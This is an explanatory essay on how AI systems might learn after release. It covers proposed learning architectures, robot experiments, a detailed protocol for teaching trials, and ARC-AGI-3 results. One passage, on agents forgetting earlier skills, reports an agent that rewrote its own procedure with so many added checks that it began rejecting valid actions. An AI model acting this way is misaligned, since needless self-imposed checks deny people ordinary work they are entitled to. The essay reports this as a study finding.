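Some actions are much more informative than others. Suppose the limit for repair is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16 millimetres of play in the binding. A book with 8 millimetres of play has an even chance of coming back, so trying it rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. A book with 1 millimetre will almost certainly come back, so trying it yields only about a third of a bit on average. The system can find the limit with four books by always choosing one in the middle of the remaining range, while working upwards from the tightest binding could take fifteen.

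The system also has to decide what to practise. Learning progress, the fall in its error over recent practice, is a better guide than surprise. If its error stays at 99% for guessing the title of the next donation and 1% for recognising paperbacks, but falls from 40% to 30% for judging bindings, it should keep practising on bindings. If it only looked for surprises, it might spend its time guessing titles, which will always be surprising.

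Finally, the system has to notice its mistakes. It can easily tell it made one when the workshop returns a book, but it gets no feedback when it wrongly sells a stamped novel. Exploration can fill the gaps in a lesson only where the learner can see the consequences of its mistakes, and for many of the librarian's 30 rules, there are no consequences it can see.

### Systems A, B and M

Engineers currently do much of this work for the machine. When a released model doesn't suit its surroundings, they collect new data, choose a training method and build another version. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts. They propose a three-part architecture that would do the work itself.

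System A learns from observation, by finding patterns in what it sees and hears and predicting what comes next. At six months, infants can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability to tell monkey faces apart, without being taught. Language models learn this way in pre-training. System A cannot choose its data and has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

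System B learns by trying things and adjusting to the results. Children learn to walk this way. They roll, crawl and wobble until they find a gait that works, rather than beginning by copying adults. System B can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it usually needs a great many attempts and a clear measure of success.

Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation, predictions of what an action will do, and a signal that something is unfamiliar and worth exploring. System B can turn the head or pick up an object, which gives System A more useful data than it would get by waiting.

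System M selects which kind of learning to use and where to send the data. It monitors a few internal signals, such as confidence, prediction error and low energy, along with built-in triggers such as someone's direct gaze, and connects or disconnects the other parts in response. It doesn't process images or movements itself. In the library, a high prediction error might make System M store the case in memory and send it to System A for more training. When no books were arriving, it could switch off the arm and replay the morning's cases, much as animals replay experience during sleep.

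Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M could respond to a teacher's pointing, eye contact or commanding tone by passing System A or B whatever the teacher is indicating. It could also give more weight to lessons from people the system has reason to trust. Current models can't do this, because their developers decide in advance which sources to trust.

Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a "blueprint" and report no experiments of their own, but they cite demonstrations of separate parts. MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned its own internal model of Go and of video games and used it to plan. Other programs explore video games by generating their own rewards for novelty, though few robots do so. In these systems, engineers still fixed the training procedure beforehand, doing the work that the proposal assigns to System M.

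The proposal for building System M is also untested. Dupoux and colleagues want its rules to be fixed from the start, as they think evolution has fixed them in animals. An outer loop would generate many initial designs, let each learn through a simulated lifetime, and keep the designs that did best. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one result, so they expect it to need millions of lifetimes. If a lifetime lasted two years and the simulator ran a thousand times faster than reality, a million lifetimes would take 2,000 years on one simulator, or about ten weeks on 10,000.

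A large company might afford that if each learner were cheap enough to run. Making the simulated world realistic enough looks harder. Dupoux and colleagues say that including teachers is especially challenging at scale, which matters because designs that developed in a world without teachers might never pay attention to one. They also acknowledge that a fixed System M may seem "a bit extreme", since people learn new ways of learning at school. They argue that fixed rules can still support learning from language and imagination, but they have not built a system that does this. They think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

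### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed are more optimistic about the timing and give teachers a smaller role. Both worked at Carmack's Keen Technologies before founding Oak Lab in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. They said on Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2026 that they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

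Their main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. The world contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. No developer can supply the right one in advance, so the agent has to keep learning.

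This is a convincing argument that some learning must happen after release, since no amount of pre-training could have included the library's unpublished rules. But it doesn't show how much learning is necessary, or that the learning has to change the weights, as Sutton insists. Researchers also disagree about how to state the hypothesis. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) objects that earlier versions put an explicit limit on the agent's capacity, and that this limit can be arbitrary. It instead treats the agent as part of its environment, so the agent is constrained however large it is.

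Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data, the artificial training data that many developers now rely on, for a similar reason. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what the drone needs to learn before anyone could generate suitable data. The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had to correct those simulators whenever they failed to match real roads. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator from experience and correct it when its predictions fail.

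Sutton pointed out that nobody learns to speak by being told how to move each muscle. A teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to find out for himself how to pronounce it. Sutton considers school a distraction for anyone trying to understand intelligence, because animals learn without it and humans did too for most of their history. Huang's co-host, Alfred Lin, replied that school had let him take in 10,000 years of human knowledge much faster than he could have through experience. Javed agreed that an agent should also learn from human culture, as part of its experience.

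That concession brings Oak Lab's goal closer to a teachable system, but the two still differ. In Oak Lab's approach, the agent's own results determine what it should learn, whereas a teacher can give an agent the answer even if it would never have seen the consequences of getting it wrong. An agent could meet Sutton's standard by mastering a job through practice and still be unable to follow the librarian's explanation. A model with fixed weights could use good notes to learn her rules, but this wouldn't count as learning in Sutton's sense.

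Javed wants individuals to teach their own copy of a model. He criticised the code-completion tool Cursor Tab because, as he understands it, the tool updates its weights from thousands of users at once. He wants to teach his model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" about what it should learn.

Oak Lab has so far offered a plan. Part of it builds on continual backpropagation, which keeps networks able to learn but has not been shown to prevent forgetting. The larger part is for agents to form their own abstract concepts and plan with them. Sutton said on the podcast that nobody in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero seems to be a clear counterexample, and Javed narrowed the claim to models that use concepts the agent has discovered itself. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab wants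 its agents to learn without storing or replaying data, and eventually to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts. Javed said that would be impossible with current memory technology.

### Keen's Atari robot

Before leaving Keen, Sutton and Javed helped build the robot that learns Atari games. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a real joystick, in which a small computer with a 5-inch screen runs the games in an emulator. Amii's summary of Carmack's 2025 talk instead mentions a real console. In the paper's version, three motors move the joystick and press its button, a camera films the screen, and coded markers beside the picture show when the player has gained or lost points. The parts cost less than $1,000.

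The robot's joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. The game shows about ten new frames in that time, so the robot has to act on what is about to happen. It updates its weights as it plays, using both its latest experience and a store of earlier moments, so the experiment doesn't test Oak Lab's aim of learning without stored data.

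Javed and colleagues had the robot learn six games, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, for five and a half hours each. They repeated each game at least four times, for a total of about 145 hours. The robot improved at every game without human intervention. Five and a half hours is short for this kind of learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network played each game for 93 hours before EWC took effect. But Javed and colleagues report the robot's average reward without any human results, so the experiment doesn't show how its sample efficiency compares with a person's.

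Its exploration was also crude. The robot chose an action about fifteen times a second and made a random choice one time in 64, or about once every four seconds. It did not look for informative moves or set itself goals, and the markers signalled when it did well or badly. Its success shows that fairly simple trial and error can work on a physical machine when the reward is frequent and clear.

After each network had learned for six hours, the researchers tested it on its own robot and on a second robot built to the same design. The networks did worse on the second robot in all six games. In *Pong*, the network moved the paddle in the right direction but consistently missed the ball by a little. The researchers then let the networks keep learning on the second robot in two games, and their performance improved. A factory could not have supplied the right timing for every robot in advance,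 so this is a small example of the big world hypothesis.

In his 2025 talk, Carmack suggested that people who expect AGI in a robot body soon test a dancing humanoid robot by asking it to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure game (Notes by Lex reproduces the remark). Keen's robot only does the learning, because its builders attached the joystick and programmed the motor positions for all 18 actions.

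### Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6

The company Physical Intelligence combines practice with human correction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces a robot's movements. It starts from a language model that can also interpret images, and then trains on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. After that, it improves at a particular task in rounds:

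1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds.
3. A program uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad. It counts every human correction as good.
4. The robot's network trains on all the attempts, including the failures, with these marks attached. When the robot works, the software asks it for actions of the good kind.

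The calculation in the third step is a way of noticing mistakes. For each moment, it compares the expected number of steps with what happened next:

advantage = steps expected before − (steps taken + steps expected now)

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. If 20 steps later it predicts 70 more, the robot is 10 steps ahead, and the advantage is +10. If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the function now predicts 130 more, the advantage is −50. The program marks an action as good if its advantage is above a threshold for that task. The robot can therefore learn which part of a long attempt went wrong, even though people judged only the final result.

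Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

This took a lot of practice. For plain T-shirts and shorts, the robot made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any corrections, and its successes per hour rose by 50%. In each of two rounds of box assembly, it made 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections. Its rate of output fell after the first round but was double the original after the second. If every attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed, the box practice would have taken 320 robot-hours. Because each box round mixed attempts with and without corrections, it's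 unclear how much the corrections contributed.

In one test, the researchers wanted the robot to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 labelled attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. A new employee who already knew how to fold shirts would need only one sentence of instruction. The robot's network could also take sentences as input, but it learned to avoid this mistake from the labelled attempts.

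| | Keen's Atari robot | π\*0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What it starts with | An untrained network and preset joystick positions | A language model and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations |
| Practice | 5.5 hours per game | 600 attempts at simple laundry; 1,920 at boxes |
| Human help during practice | None | Labels, resets and some corrections |
| When its weights change | While it plays | Between rounds of practice |
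| Main result | Improved at all six games | Over 90% success on most tasks |

Neither robot is teachable in the library's sense. Keen's robot has no teacher. Physical Intelligence's can benefit from one, but the teacher must be able to operate it remotely, and the lesson has no effect until engineers set up a new round of training. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people also have to reset the scene and that their robot explores mostly through chance variation in its movements. They suggest continuous updating as future work. Keen's robot, which Javed and colleagues described seven months later, updates continuously but on much simpler tasks. Dupoux and colleagues cite several robotics projects from 2026 that correct or adapt a robot while it works, but consider them minor variations on a system that is rigid overall.

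These results show that a body matters for learning physical skills, but not that every learner needs one. Simulations leave out delays, wear and small differences between machines. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that an agent could operate entirely on the internet and learn, for example, to route data or assist a user. A learner needs to act and see the results, which a program can do by moving a file or sending a book to the repair workshop. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, tests exploration entirely in software.

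### Developmental robotics and the barrier at age two

Developmental roboticists give a robot some basic abilities and try to have it acquire the rest in roughly the order that infants do. One of the best-known attempts was Cog, a humanoid torso with arms and a movable head, which Brooks began at MIT in 1993. He hoped it would develop abstract thought from bodily experience.

In 1996 Matthew Marjanović and colleagues described how a robot named Cog taught itself to point. It looked at a target, moved its arm, saw where its hand had ended up, and used the error to improve the next attempt. Cog learned this without a teacher, but it was still a long way from following a lesson. In 2018 Rodney Brooks included the object recognition of a two-year-old among his four goals for the field.

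In their 2023 review, Stefik and Price found that developmental robotics projects had typically stopped short of the abilities of a child of about two, a limit they call the "Toddler Barrier". The later stages of their proposed path include curiosity, imitation, imagination, play and language, which also make a child easy to teach.

The barrier may exist because the abilities depend on each other. A robot needs to understand what it sees to act sensibly, but it learns to see partly by acting. Dupoux and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and use simulated evolution to try to get around it. Another possible reason is that physical practice is slow and breaks things, and a robot meant to have a childhood would need to withstand years of it. Even Keen's small robot wore out its plastic gears and a joystick before its builders fitted metal parts and smoothed its movements. They also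 added a reflex that briefly switches off a motor when the current gets too high.

A third reason is that learning becomes much more social around age two. A robot that doesn't understand speech must discover nearly everything itself, without the help that a child who understands speech can get from anyone nearby. The robot would also need people to talk to it for months or years, which few laboratories can provide.

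Language models have changed this last problem the most. A robot no longer needs years of conversation to learn to speak, because its makers can start with a network that can already interpret instructions. Physical Intelligence's model writes its next subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before the robot moves. These networks also contain much knowledge about objects, which makes the chicken-and-egg problem less severe.

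Language models acquire language from an enormous amount of text, but this doesn't give them a two-year-old's ability to go on learning from whatever happens next. Carmack wrote on a slide for his 2025 talk at Amii's conference that "LLMs can know everything without learning anything". That is too strong, since a language model can learn within its context window and keep notes. Still, a robot built on one may understand the word "collar" from the start yet need hundreds of attempts to fold a shirt with the collar facing up.

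## Running a teaching trial

A final test, such as having the robot fold the orange T-shirt, measures only how skilled a system is at that moment. A teaching trial also has to measure what the system could do before the lesson, how much teaching it received and what it can still do weeks later.

In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009), Laird, Wray and colleagues argued that an evaluation should start from an explicit claim about how changing one thing affects another. In a teaching trial, the evaluator changes the lesson and measures the effect on the score. Laird and colleagues listed "instructability", how well a system accepts knowledge from another agent, among the properties worth measuring, but chose not to propose a test.

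Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) observed in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that most AI tests still measured performance at a single point in time, although change is what distinguishes adaptive systems from others. They wanted tests to cover learning rate, retention, transfer (applying what was taught to cases the lesson did not cover) and interference from other tasks. They also thought it futile to look for one set of tasks that would suit every system. The eight steps below therefore work with any task, and the library is the example.

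| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a task absent from the training data | The system learned the answers before release |
| 2. Test before teaching | It could already do the task, or guesses well |
| 3. Teach under a fixed protocol, and count hours and corrections | Extra help explains the result |
| 4. Test on unseen cases | It memorised the examples in the lesson |
| 5. Test transfer | It can handle only the kinds of case it met in the lesson |
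| 6. Teach other things | The lesson survived only because nothing competed with it |
| 7. Test again after a delay | The lesson lasted only as long as the conversation |
| 8. Retest old skills | The system gained one skill by losing another |

### Before the lesson

The library's rules are suitable because nobody has published them. An evaluator without such a task can make one by disguising something familiar. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025), a study of whether models can learn from grammar books, created "new" languages by enciphering French and Latin. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) used a database of product reviews with obscure table names, in which electronics prices were in cents and other prices in dollars. Disguised tasks have a drawback if their rules are arbitrary. A pupil who knows why the library keeps stamped books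 can work out what to do with a withdrawn one, but can't reason this way from a rule that has no purpose.

The task also needs to leave room for improvement. Asawa and colleagues accept only tasks on which systems start well below the maximum, because a system that already scores 95% can gain at most five points.

In the first test, the evaluator should explain what the five bins are and ask for one bin per book. Bieger and colleagues point out that a child left alone with a multiple-choice test might tick the boxes in a pretty pattern. A system that misunderstands the question may likewise score low, and its later improvement would then partly reflect a better understanding of the test.

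The evaluator shouldn't say which answers were right, since that would be teaching. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the same test task repeatedly but lets them learn only from the tasks in between. Nobody can stop a volunteer from remembering a book, so the library needs different books for each test. If the evaluator draws them at random from one large pool, the tests should be about equally hard.

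### During the lesson

The librarian gets up to six hours with each pupil and may explain, demonstrate, answer questions and correct mistakes. She must not see the test books. She will probably teach better with practice, so the AI system should not always come first or last.

Someone else records the time and counts the corrections. Corrections can carry different amounts of information. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares agents that learn only whether they succeeded with agents that also receive the full correct sequence of actions after a failure. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built around professional assignments, gives an intermediate amount of information. After a failed attempt, the agent learns which category of requirement it missed, but not the specific requirement or the answer, and it may resubmit once. In the library, the three kinds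 of correction, from least to most informative, would be "wrong", "wrong, look at the stamps" and "wrong, we sell our own books once they're withdrawn". The person keeping the record should count each kind separately.

The work counted toward a lesson should also include engineers' time. Laird and colleagues noted that evaluations usually measure how a system behaves and leave out the work that went into it. They use the term "incrementality" for how much additional knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs for a new task. If an engineer rewrites the system's instructions after a bad first hour, the time spent rewriting them counts as part of the lesson.

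Because software can be copied, the evaluator can also find out which part of a lesson helped. The study of enciphered languages separated a grammar book's explanations from its translated examples, because a model might learn from the examples alone. The librarian could teach one copy of the system with explanations and another with only sorted books.

### After the lesson

The pupil then sorts unseen books without the librarian in the room. A separate set contains exceptions that she never mentioned but that follow from reasons she gave. One is a book with the library's stamp and a handwritten note from a former head librarian releasing it for sale.

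This measures transfer as a score on new cases. Bieger and colleagues also define it as time saved. Suppose a system takes six hours to learn one library's rules, then learns another's in four hours instead of six. The first lesson saved two hours on the second. But the two lessons took ten hours together, so teaching the first library's rules just to prepare for the second would take four hours longer than teaching the second alone.

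The pupil next learns ten other jobs over 30 days. Some should resemble the first, such as sorting books for a charity shop that sells them regardless of their stamps. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) describes trials that place near-miss facts, genuine updates and unreliable contradictions between a lesson and its test. A system that repeats the latest thing it heard will make mistakes in such trials. Every pupil should learn the jobs in the same order, because Yang and colleagues found that changing the task order could change which agent ranked highest.

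The 30 days alone are a harder test for people than for software, because a volunteer forgets during an idle month and a saved file doesn't change. The ten jobs are the main test for the AI system, because they add notes that may contradict the old ones or change weights that the first lesson relied on.

Finally, the evaluator retests old skills, such as writing letters or answering catalogue questions, using the same tests the system took before the lesson. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents lost some of their earlier abilities whether they adapted by changing their working procedures, skill libraries, weights or memories. In one experiment, an agent rewrote its procedure to cope with difficult airline, retail and telecom tasks. It added so many checks that it began rejecting valid actions and did worse on simple tasks. The retest should therefore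 include easy tasks that nobody expects the system to fail.

### Three controls

The score may rise after the lesson for reasons other than the librarian's rules, since the system has also had hours of practice and more time to work out what the evaluator wants. A fresh copy should therefore get an irrelevant lesson of the same length, perhaps on laying out the library's newsletter, before taking the same test. If its score rises from 24% to 35%, 11 points of any improvement after the real lesson probably have nothing to do with the rules.

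*VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for programming agents, uses a passage of everyday sentences as its irrelevant lesson. Three models did slightly worse with this passage than with no memory, so extra text alone did not help them.

A lesson on another library's rules would be a stricter control, because it also teaches the system how to sort books. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows why the evaluator should change the relevant fact as well as remove it. In a test where robot-control models had to remember a colour, swapping a stored memory for one with a different fact changed 14.2% of outcomes, compared with 13.1% for a memory with the same fact and 11.9% for a tiny numerical disturbance. The models reacted to changes in memory, but the experiment gave no clear evidence that they used the fact itself.

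The evaluator should also test the taught system without its notes. If its score drops to the old level, the notes held the lesson. If the score stays high, the lesson may be in the weights, which she can check by comparing the system with a copy saved before the lesson. Asawa and colleagues run each system on the same problems with and without its accumulated experience and count the difference as learning. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), erasing agents' notes partway through a task lowered their success rate by 14.1 points on average, while substituting notes from another task in the same setting lowered it by 11.5. The second drop may have been smaller because the substituted notes still contained some general advice.

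If human novices learn from the same teacher as the AI, their results show whether the lesson was any good. *SLATE* (2026) tested 30 people and a small AI model before and after they studied language lessons on slides made by three AI systems. With the best slides, people gained 15.6 points and the model 5.5. With the worst, people lost 2.7 points and the model 2.5. Without the human scores, researchers might have blamed the model for its poor result with the worst slides, which didn't help people either.

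### A worked trial

Suppose the librarian teaches one AI system and ten volunteers. Each test uses 200 unseen books. The system sorts all of them, and each volunteer sorts 20. The results, which are invented, are as follows:

| Test | System | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 24% | 22% |
| After the lesson | 84% | 88% |
| New exceptions | 62% | 70% |
| After 30 days and ten other jobs | 78% | 80% |

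Random guessing among five bins would score 20% on average, so neither the system nor the volunteers seem to have known the rules beforehand.

Normalized gain is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (after − before) ÷ (100 − before)

This is (84 − 24) ÷ (100 − 24), or 79%, for the system and (88 − 22) ÷ (100 − 22), or 85%, for the volunteers. According to *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007), the measure was already about half a century old and popular in physics education. Asawa and colleagues use it for AI systems. *EducationQ* (2025), which tests how well language models teach other models, uses the plain difference in points instead.

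The choice between raw and normalized gain matters when pupils start at different levels. A pupil who goes from 20% to 60% gains 40 points, and one who goes from 80% to 92% gains only 12. But their normalized gains are 50% and 60%, which puts the second pupil ahead. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) shows that the choice of measure can even change whether students with more prior knowledge appear to learn more or less. In the library, the starting scores are so close that both measures put the volunteers slightly ahead.

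The other two measures show how much of the gain lasts and how much of it carries over to new exceptions:

retention = (delayed score − before) ÷ (after − before)

transfer = (score on exceptions − before) ÷ (after − before)

The system retains 54 of its 60 points, or 90%, and the volunteers retain 58 of 66, or 88%. Transfer is 38 ÷ 60, or 63%, for the system and 48 ÷ 66, or 73%, for the volunteers. The transfer figures assume that, before the lesson, each would have scored the same on the exceptions as on ordinary books. A more careful trial would check this in the first test. Neither measure means much when the gain is small. For example, a system that improves from 24% to 26% and stays there has 100% retention.

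Yang and colleagues instead measure forgetting in points, by averaging how far later scores fall below a reference score taken after an initial period of learning. Scores above the reference count as zero forgetting. With one later test, the system has forgotten 6 points and the volunteers 8. With many tests, random variation can count as forgetting. If a score alternates between 5 points above the reference and 5 below, the measured forgetting is 2.5 points, even though the system hasn't changed overall.

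The gap between 84% and 88% could also be due to chance. For two scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each from *n* books, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*]

With scores of 0.84 and 0.88 and 200 books each, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the volunteers' real advantage could be anything from minus 3 to 11 points. The trial shows neither that they are better nor that the system is just as good. Each side would have to sort nearly 600 books to reduce the margin to 4 points.

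The 8-point gap on new exceptions is also inconclusive, because its margin of error is about 9 points. The system's 6-point drop after 30 days is inconclusive too, with a margin of about 8. Its 60-point improvement has a margin of about 8 as well, so the system clearly got much better at sorting.

The real margins are probably wider, because the formula treats every decision as independent, but one confused volunteer may get most of her 20 books wrong. Tablan and colleagues had a similar problem with repeated attempts at the same task, so they resampled whole tasks rather than single attempts. The library could resample volunteers rather than single decisions. The library also has only one taught system, and a second copy might learn more or less from the same librarian. Asawa and colleagues run each system five times. Doing this in the library would take up to 30 hours of teaching, but it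 would show whether the first result was typical.

### Ninety corrections or forty

Now suppose the system needed 90 corrections to reach 84%, while the volunteers needed an average of 40 to reach 88%. The system gained about 0.7 points per correction and the volunteers about 1.7. Whether the system passes depends on what the library wanted to know:

| Bar | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% after the lesson and 75% after 30 days | 84% and 78% | Pass |
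| No more than 15 points behind volunteers after the lesson, allowing for sampling error | At most about 11 points behind | Pass |
| No more corrections than a volunteer needs | 90 against 40 | Fail |
| Fewer corrections in total for three branches with the same rules | 90 against 120 | Pass |

The last row assumes that the library can copy the taught system, while each branch has to train its own volunteer. With two branches, the volunteers would still need fewer corrections than the system, 80 against 90.

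The 50 extra corrections take the librarian little time, and the mistakes behind them do little harm while she is checking every book. For a care robot, the same number of mistakes could decide whether it passes. The evaluator should therefore set the passing standard before the trial, so that a vendor can't choose the row that suits its product.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, recommends comparing learners after equal amounts of experience. The librarian could save a copy of the system after 40 corrections and test it separately. If the copy scored 60%, the volunteers would clearly be learning faster. If it scored 82%, the last 50 corrections would have added little, and the system would seem slow mostly because the teaching continued.

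### How a trial can mislead

A first score well above both guessing and the volunteers' score is the usual sign that the task was in the training data. A low first score doesn't prove that the task is new, because a system may have learned the rules in training but fail to connect them to the task at first. It may then start following rules that the librarian hasn't taught yet. To check, she can reverse a few rules and teach them to a fresh copy. If it keeps making the old choices despite her corrections, it probably learned the original rules in training.

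A teacher can do the pupil's work without intending to. Suppose the librarian says "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and allows a second try. A pupil that guesses among five bins gets 20% right on the first try. On the second, it guesses among the other four bins and gets a quarter of the remaining 80% right, which doubles its score to 40% even though it has learned nothing. A large drop in score when the pupil works alone, with one try per book, is a sign of this problem. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the grader works separately from the agent, and reviewers check the tasks for leaked answers.

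A harness that stores answers can look like it has learned rules. It scores very well on books from the lesson but little better than before on new ones. Tablan and colleagues gave agents the same 97 banking tasks four times. After a failure, some agents could store a rule based on the correct actions, including the exact values that mattered. These agents improved, which shows that an agent can use a correction when the same request returns. That is useful to a bank, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could handle a different request. Tablan and colleagues work for the company whose memory system they tested, so an independent trial with new requests would be valuable.

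A system may not be able to use the answer to a new problem even when the answer is in its notes. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) found that a stored memory improved the result in 36.0% of cases where it contained the answer, compared with 6.8% of matched cases where it did not. An evaluator should test the system's decisions, because having the right rule in its notes doesn't show that it will follow the rule.

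An average score can hide the loss of a skill. Suppose a system scores 80% on each of five old skills before the lesson. Afterwards, four have risen to 85% and letter-writing has fallen to 60%, but the average is still 80%. Only the separate scores show the drop. The same problem arises with the 30 library rules. A test of 200 books has only six or seven per rule on average, so a system that has forgotten one rule entirely might lose just three percentage points. The evaluator needs more books for any rule where a mistake would be serious.

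Reporting only the best run makes a system look better than it is. If its scores average 84% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five runs will average nearly 89%, which is higher than the volunteers' score. The sign of this is a single score reported without the number of runs or how much they varied. The same bias arises when developers save several versions during training and report the one that did best on the test. *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (2021), which studies a teacher model and a student model, scores the student's final version instead, because caregivers cannot return a child to an earlier stage of learning.

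## How current systems do

The main published tests of current models each cover only part of a trial like the library's. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning without a teacher, CL-bench tests learning from documents, and neither measures how much the model retains a week later. Results vary widely between tests. In September 2026, a model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. In July, models using one of the better methods for following the rules in new documents solved fewer than 30% of their tasks.

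### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

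Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player who forgets a rule will get stuck. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games would assume only the Core Knowledge that Chollet recommended. They also tested pairs of games, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs put together.

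The score depends on how few actions a player needs, and thinking between actions costs nothing. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model such games, gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* ÷ *a*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model took. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions for every level of a six-level game, and a model completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so it gets (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or 14%, for the game. A model that finished all six levels with twice as many actions as the baseline would get only 25%.

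To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games, with ten people trying each one. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who gave up don't affect it, so an average person would score below 100%. When the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

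The foundation keeps 55 games out of public view for testing companies' models. The scores on them rose quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure, which comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper, is extremely low. A model that completed only the tutorial of each six-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%.

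### One model with two harnesses

Astra had the same weights in both tests, but the harnesses differed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

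OpenAI had argued for these two features in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed a similar effect.

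TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", the model presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from how the adapter handles the history.

The 99.9% score is for the model together with software that preserves its work. It seems the fairer score to compare with people's, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so a buyer would get them too. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, since all their models work under the same conditions. OpenAI's best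 score on that harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. TNW acknowledges that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap that reflects both a better model and a different harness.

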